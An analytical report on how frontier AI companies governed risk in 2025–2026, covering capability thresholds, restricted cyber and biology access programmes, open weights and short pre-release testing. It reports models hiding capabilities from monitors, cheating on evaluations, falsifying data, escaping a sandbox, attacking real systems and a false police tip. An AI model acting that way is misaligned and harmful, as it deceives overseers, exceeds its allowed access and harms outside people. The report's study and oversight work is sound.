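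Still, the finding weakens both kinds of safety argument. If a model can hide its capabilities, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks them, and a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence that the model is contained.

Anthropic's decision in 2025 was mostly about what users might do after release. By 2026, OpenAI had to make similar judgements during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training. It also describes new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

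### Thresholds that are hard to measure

OpenAI's hacking threshold is fairly easy to test because an attack either works or fails, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many".

Automated AI research is much harder to measure. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

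Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold increase overall. A second year at that rate would multiply the total by nine again, making it 81-fold. A company progressing twice as fast would achieve that 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold growth.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it considered a case in which AI tools sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. The choice is defensible, but it means Anthropic could come to depend heavily on its models for research without crossing the threshold. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

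Once a model crosses the threshold in this definition, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report about it that has important redactions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Whether that amounts to a doubling depends on how Anthropic chooses to measure progress and which earlier period it chooses for comparison.

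Exact test scores would be easier to check. According to METR, the frameworks of xAI and Magic, a smaller AI company, rely heavily on them. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024, arguing that they could miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. Both arguments are fair, but outsiders are less able to tell when a company has crossed a flexible threshold.

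### Tests that models outgrow

When a model scores 100% on a test, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do or distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI could replace ExploitBench with tests that use newer flaws and expert attacks, but models will eventually score 100% on those too. This is mainly a problem for a company trying to prove that its model lacks a dangerous skill. If the model passes every test of that skill, the company can only build harder tests or stop making the claim.

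In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for AI research capabilities. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out such capabilities was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was limiting the danger from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic wrote this explanation for Opus 4.6 before it was sure that it needed one, as it had done with the containment argument for Opus 4.

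That is probably the best available response to tests that no longer work. Companies still need good tests, though, because they must also measure how well their safeguards work, and attackers learn to get round those safeguards.

### Harms without a threshold

None of the three companies sets a threshold for emotional dependence, bias or ordinary fraud. Anthropic reserves its framework for catastrophes such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on society. Some other companies have gone further. METR found that the chipmaker Nvidia included large-scale unlawful discrimination in its framework, and that the Canadian AI company Cohere included discriminatory outcomes and child sexual exploitation in its own.

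Manipulation falls between the two groups. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting its legal duties. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The threshold covers a model that substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and causes severe harm. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night would probably not meet it.

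The flattering GPT-4o update would not have come near any of these thresholds. OpenAI's later promise to block launches over such problems is not part of the framework. OpenAI's overview of Astra also reports better results than Sol's on requests to commit fraud and on protections for users under 18. Those results are useful, but beating the previous model is not a fixed standard, so OpenAI could report a worse result next time without crossing any threshold.

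Anthropic replies that it wants to keep the framework focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. If it listed every possible harm, staff might spend their time filling in forms. A company can also usually correct a biased or flattering model, but it might be unable to undo the harm if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

But a company can correct a harm only if it notices the harm. Companies could set launch limits for a few common harms, such as how often a model may encourage a delusion in tests, without requiring the same security they need for weapons. The limits would be imperfect, but staff would have to explain why they were exceeding one.

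### When the company judges itself

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment published on Substack, makes a similar criticism and calls the framework's governance section thin. That section mentions reviews and procedures for escalating concerns, but the framework doesn't identify who decides whether the risk is acceptable.

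*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objected that OpenAI didn't say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. In the Astra decision, OpenAI judged a 91.5% refusal rate, together with its other safeguards, to be good enough. Without a stated standard, readers can't know whether it would have accepted 80%.

Anthropic says that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, it commissions outside reviewers about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but they don't assess whether its conclusions were right.

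In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before work continues on any frontier training run of the kind it had paused. It would like these documents to become as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but treats this as a long-term aim because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

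There is also a practical case for letting companies judge their own models, since their staff know the models best and did find the warning signs in Opus 4 and Astra. Anthropic added safeguards while it was still unsure, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. An outside reviewer with the same evidence might have made the same decisions. Cases in which a company's tests find nothing wrong are harder, because the public then has little reason to ask whether someone else would have tested differently.

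## Limited release, verified access and withholding

A company that has doubts about a model can still give it to only some people, or release it in steps with checks in between, which is usually called staged release. OpenAI did the second in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it feared people would use to write fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

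When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), described what the company had learned while holding the model back. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company thought this was not reliable enough for the detector to be used alone.

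The lack of misuse could mean that the caution was unnecessary, or that nine months was too short for anyone to find a profitable use for fake text. Each stage was also permanent because anyone could download the weights, although OpenAI could still delay the next stage.

### What a company can still see and undo

Companies now have more options than OpenAI used in 2019. The table goes from the most restricted to the most open.

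| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can observe | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and AI agents | Whatever it chooses to log | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners | Organisations it picks | Partners' requests, as far as contracts allow | Filters and access for each partner |
| Verified access | Applicants who pass its checks | Requests, and who is making them | Filters for each level of access; any user's access |
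| General release with filters | Any customer | Requests, as far as privacy terms allow | Filters for everyone; the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Almost nothing outside its own service | Future versions only |

Privacy limits what a company can observe. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all requests for 30 days, including those from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Some customers objected. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does any human review itself. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data kept, which makes Anthropic less likely to notice if they misuse it.

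A company can also repair the filters on a model it hosts, as Anthropic did during Fable 5's suspension in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's filters and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, then restored the model. The repair reached every user at once, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

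Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Suspending Fable 5 therefore had not cut off anyone's access to this particular ability.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could fix flaws in widely used software before criminals had a similar tool. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

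In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning. Claude Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and he expected other models to catch up soon.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had already been using a public model, so the increase suggests that the restricted model made a real difference.

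Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the code's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

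Business customers, meanwhile, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers repairing their own code. The flaws they fixed may also have been less serious. Still, it seems that defenders could do a lot without Mythos, and that those who had it could not do much unless they had programmers to spare.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

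In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release such a model generally and that, as far as it knew, no other company had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards strong enough, ending a nine-week restriction on Mythos-class models.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the filters on Fable 5 were blunt. They sent nearly all hacking requests, legitimate or malicious, to a weaker model, which is easier than telling the two apart. Anthropic had also offered outsiders rewards for breaking the filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

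Defenders had to wait longer for the hacking skills themselves. In August, Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 scans of their own code. Any customer could then use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. On October 6, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic let security workers in general apply for access to Mythos. As of December, people who have not passed Anthropic's checks still can't use the full abilities.

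三村 (2026) reports in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* that Glasswing had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by October. Yet Anthropic (2026) wrote that month that it had not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Todd reports that security experts made the same point in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

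How much time Glasswing gained depends on when other companies developed similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within six to 12 months. Only three months later, OpenAI released Astra, though with its own safeguards. In tests, Astra had exploited previously unknown browser flaws.

### Checking the user instead of the request

OpenAI relied less on choosing partners. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from an engineer who wants to fix them or from an attacker. Because both would use the same words, OpenAI also needs to know who is asking.

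Verified users could do riskier security work with fewer interruptions, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. It also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

In April, OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic had roughly 50 Glasswing partners around then.

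OpenAI's approach reaches many more defenders, but an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. A verified employee can turn dishonest, or a criminal can steal the employee's account, so the company still has to monitor what people do with their access.

Anthropic started its own Cyber Verification Program in spring 2026, at first for its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides access into three levels and adds Mythos 5.1 to all of them. The top two levels are for "red teams", people who look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

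| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Organisations whose testers attack systems | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids |
| Work unlocked | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
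| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program* gives the details. An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must confirm that it does background checks and controls the devices its testers use. It must also show evidence of its work, which for a security firm might be an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

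A small testing firm can qualify for access another way if it is at least a year old and has two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. It needs separate approval to use that access to serve clients. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

No level of access permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also requires applicants to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key can be used.

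Biologists have also had to wait. Fable 5 originally sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly to help people with health questions and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off-limits, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

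Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold, but restricted access means that researchers limited to Fable or Opus can't get the same help. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, lets approved scientists use Mythos with biology filters suited to professional research while the other filters stay on. The first participants had enrolled by late August, and by November researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

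OpenAI also has a biology programme. Applicants need a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. That excludes independent researchers, who can get Anthropic's Defense Access for security work. The stricter rule is defensible when a mistake could help someone make a pathogen, but it means applicants are judged partly on their institution's reputation.

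### Giving people the results but not the model

A company can also let people use what a model produces without letting them give it instructions. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security firms would build Mythos 5 into their products. A hospital using such a product could receive a list of suggested repairs but could not ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI had begun something similar in June with its Daybreak partner programme, which lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 in services for their customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

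This kind of access should be much harder to misuse, and a small hospital can use it without having security experts who can pass a verification check. But it works only for tasks already built into a product, and a defender facing an unusual problem may need to query the model directly. Even a list of flaws can help an attacker who gets hold of it, so Anthropic's own scanning tool is for code that the customer owns.

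### Open weights can't be recalled

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, warns developers that after an open release, they effectively cannot shut down systems that others build on the model. Users can also remove the filters, so a developer that wants to make an open-weight model safer has to change the model itself before releasing it.

Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

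The removal took only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, off what would have been a 57.5-point gain. The effect was probably small because hacking depends heavily on general skill with software. A model that can trace a fault through a large program can often work out how to exploit it, even if its training data included little about attacks. Removing that general skill would also ruin the model for ordinary programmers.

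Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may not give lasting protection, because someone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on the missing material. An attacker can also try again after a failure, so a somewhat lower success rate mostly delays them. Leaving out material may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, which a model can't easily work out from other subjects.

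Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after launching the model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Until then, it could have added filters or withdrawn the model. Twelve days is a short time to discover how people misuse a model, and a longer hosted period would give developers more time to find problems while they can still act on them.

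Open weights offer defenders a strong advantage that verified access can't. A small company or a government with little money can run the model on private data without asking a foreign company for permission, and nobody can cut off its access in a dispute.

### Who has to wait

Glasswing gave private companies a large say in national security. CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, was supposed to advise industries on the danger from Mythos Preview, but two sources told Axios in April that it had no access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some other government agencies and more than 40 companies and organisations did have access.

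Anthropic sensibly chose partners by starting where a successful attack would hurt the most people, but this rule favours organisations that are already large. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first partners, sell security products, and early access may have helped them against smaller competitors.

Smaller organisations benefit indirectly, because fixes to Windows or Firefox protect everyone who installs them. They get less help with software they wrote themselves. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts organisations that are slow to update at greater risk for a while. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

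To reduce the gap, Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and in October it launched free security scans for open-source projects. These measures help with money and access, but volunteers still need time to check the results.

Organisations outside rich countries may wait longest for access. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it planned to expand access much further. But when the US government allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume after the June suspension, US organisations got it first, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at launch. A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio, and attackers can reach both equally easily.

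General release would have given all defenders equal access, but it would have given attackers the same tools, so it is a poor remedy for most of these complaints. Anthropic could instead publish its selection criteria and the number of applicants it turned down from each country. Outsiders could then judge whether applicants had to wait because of real security concerns or just because they didn't already know the company.

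### Models that might never leave the company

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

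Some of the employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

They gave two technical reasons for their concern. More capable models get better at cheating to earn training rewards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write misleading reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them.

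OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Six days later, it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter. But the sources have seen models that outsiders haven't, and some of their claims fit what the companies have published. OpenAI, for example, had already disclosed that Astra could hide sabotage from its monitors when prompted to do so.

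Keeping a model inside the company removes some dangers. Outsiders can't jailbreak it, and the company can monitor every conversation and turn the model off. But staff use these models as agents with access to valuable systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test were running on unreleased models, so holding back the release did not protect Hugging Face. Thieves might also steal the weights.

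Withholding a model also reserves its benefits for its owner. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If the strongest models stay internal, their owners could pull further ahead in research and business, while the public and most governments would have little idea how far ahead they were.

Some insiders suggested to Mills that companies could keep the models to themselves and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. That would share some of the benefits, much as the security tools built on Mythos do. But fewer outsiders would be able to find faults, because only staff and invited testers could examine the models. Amazon's researchers discovered the weakness in Fable 5's filters because they could use the model.

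## How much time testing gets before release

Invited testers often have only a few days with a new model before its release. The company's own staff have longer because they can test early versions during training. Companies publish the length of only some tests, so the rest of the evidence comes from testers' reports and from staff who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### From six months to a few days

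OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Windows Central cited a person familiar with the process who said testers found dangerous abilities two months in. A one-week test might have missed those abilities.

A year later, OpenAI's safety team reportedly had about a week to test GPT-4o. The company had already sent invitations to the launch party, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." But OpenAI had let outside red-teamers try versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its May 13 launch. Both accounts can be true if the outsiders tried unfinished versions and the safety team had only a week to check the final one.

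In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the approach "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* links the complaint to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. But METR, a nonprofit tester, worked on o3 and a smaller model for two to three weeks, so not every tester was limited to days.

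The table gives the clearest published figures. Most come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, who had Claude collect them from system cards and testers' reports and then spot-checked the results. The testers include Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models; SecureBio, which studies biological threats; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

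| Model | Released | Tester | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | About six months | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | About a week | Anonymous staff |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Tester |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Company |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Company; tester |
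| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | "Days" | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Tester |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Tester |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Company |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Company |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Company |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Company |
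| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Company |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most tests of severe risks. All of the 2026 figures are less than a third of that. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to the recommendation. OpenAI had given METR a first version of the model four weeks before launch, so a longer test is possible when a company plans for one.

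The figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with the earlier GPT-4.5, and tests of unpublished length may have been longer. Still, the anonymous complaints from 2024 and 2025 look more credible now that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported three-day tests.

Twenty business days is four weeks, which is how often Anthropic has recently released a model. If outsiders tested every model for that long, they would finish one just as the next was released. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that basic access might be enough for a minor update. That would leave more time for major updates, though the company would presumably decide which updates were minor.

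Many models don't get a full outside report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on two individual models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic alone released 12 models that year.

### What the testers could not conclude

Outside testers can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but they can't examine its internal workings. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in a limited preview in June 2026. METR received both the final version and one without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning, but still could not reliably measure what the model could do (METR, 2026).

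METR tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted its cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not trust any of these numbers. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its judgement was only partly independent of the company's.

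OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of those days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

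Despite the apparently huge improvement, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time to test. The other reason was that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason. Apollo couldn't compare this with Sol because, unlike METR, it had not been able to see Sol's reasoning.

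UK AISI found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's tests had missed. It gave the model very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, such attacks occurred in 2 of 500 runs. In OpenAI's test of a similar temptation, Astra had made no attacks.

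Astra often identified UK AISI's network as possibly simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted errors in the simulation. UK AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour, and was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI released the model and published the results on the same day.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received a first version 12 days before launch and a second two days later, and it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Its refusal is useful to readers, who might otherwise be reassured by a hurried test that found nothing alarming.

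### Why testing takes time

Testers may need to rewrite a model's instructions, give it better tools or train it further to draw out its full ability. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. Instead, they rely on existing methods, which mostly find obvious weaknesses.

Testing agents is slow because they may work for hours or days. OpenAI described a model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit its access, then found one and uploaded its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had seemed safer because they gave up on that part. A tester who stopped every run after half an hour would have missed the new model's escape.

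Trials with people are slower still. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had to write their plans before anyone could grade them. Hiring more graders can shorten the grading, but each participant still needs time to do the task.

Late changes to a model can make earlier tests less useful. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days. If a company changes its model after testing, it has to repeat the tests or assume that the results still apply. Charnock and colleagues point out that long tests also have this problem, because a model may change a lot in 20 business days. One solution is to start testing early on an unfinished version, then reserve a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

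Testers then have to write up their results soon enough for the company to use them. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before launch. That was enough time to add a filter or postpone the release, but probably not to retrain the model.

Automation has made some testing much faster. Apollo ran its data task on Astra 30,000 times in three days, including the control group. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and used another model to look for misbehaviour. That model flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Models can also invent jailbreaks, grade answers and write much of the code for new tests.

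But Apollo had plenty of runs and still could not draw a conclusion from them. Automation doesn't shorten a trial with human participants, and a model's honesty and awareness of being tested are hard to grade automatically. Somebody also has to decide what to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so more days of the same tests would not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

METR would rather examine companies at regular intervals than rush to test each model before its release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks assessing the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) considers this approach "much more promising" for finding models that act against their developers' wishes. Regular examinations could give outsiders time to study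 a family of models without delaying a launch, but they don't replace testing each product before it goes on sale.

### System cards that came late or changed

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8, 87 days after releasing the model. The card described testing done before the launch, but some of the outside red-teaming continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Customers had to decide whether to use GPT-4o without seeing the evidence, and outsiders couldn't point out gaps in it while OpenAI could still fill them. Other cards have covered only some of the models in a series. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

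OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it released the model, then revised the card on three later dates that month. Six days after the launch, it added a warning that finding no failures in the alignment tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. Nineteen days after the launch, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up incorrectly.

OpenAI listed these changes at the top of the card, where they are easy to find. An early card with a public list of corrections is much more useful than a perfect one three months late. But the corrections suggest that OpenAI was still checking parts of its evidence when it released the model.

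### Tests that reached real people

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They also lacked the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

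Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a site where programmers download Python software. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs.

Anthropic pointed out that the models had only been trying to solve the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The false information about the simulation explains much of this behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them.

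Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident on October 9. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

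Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. In other cases disclosed that day, Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". With a weaker spam filter, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist.

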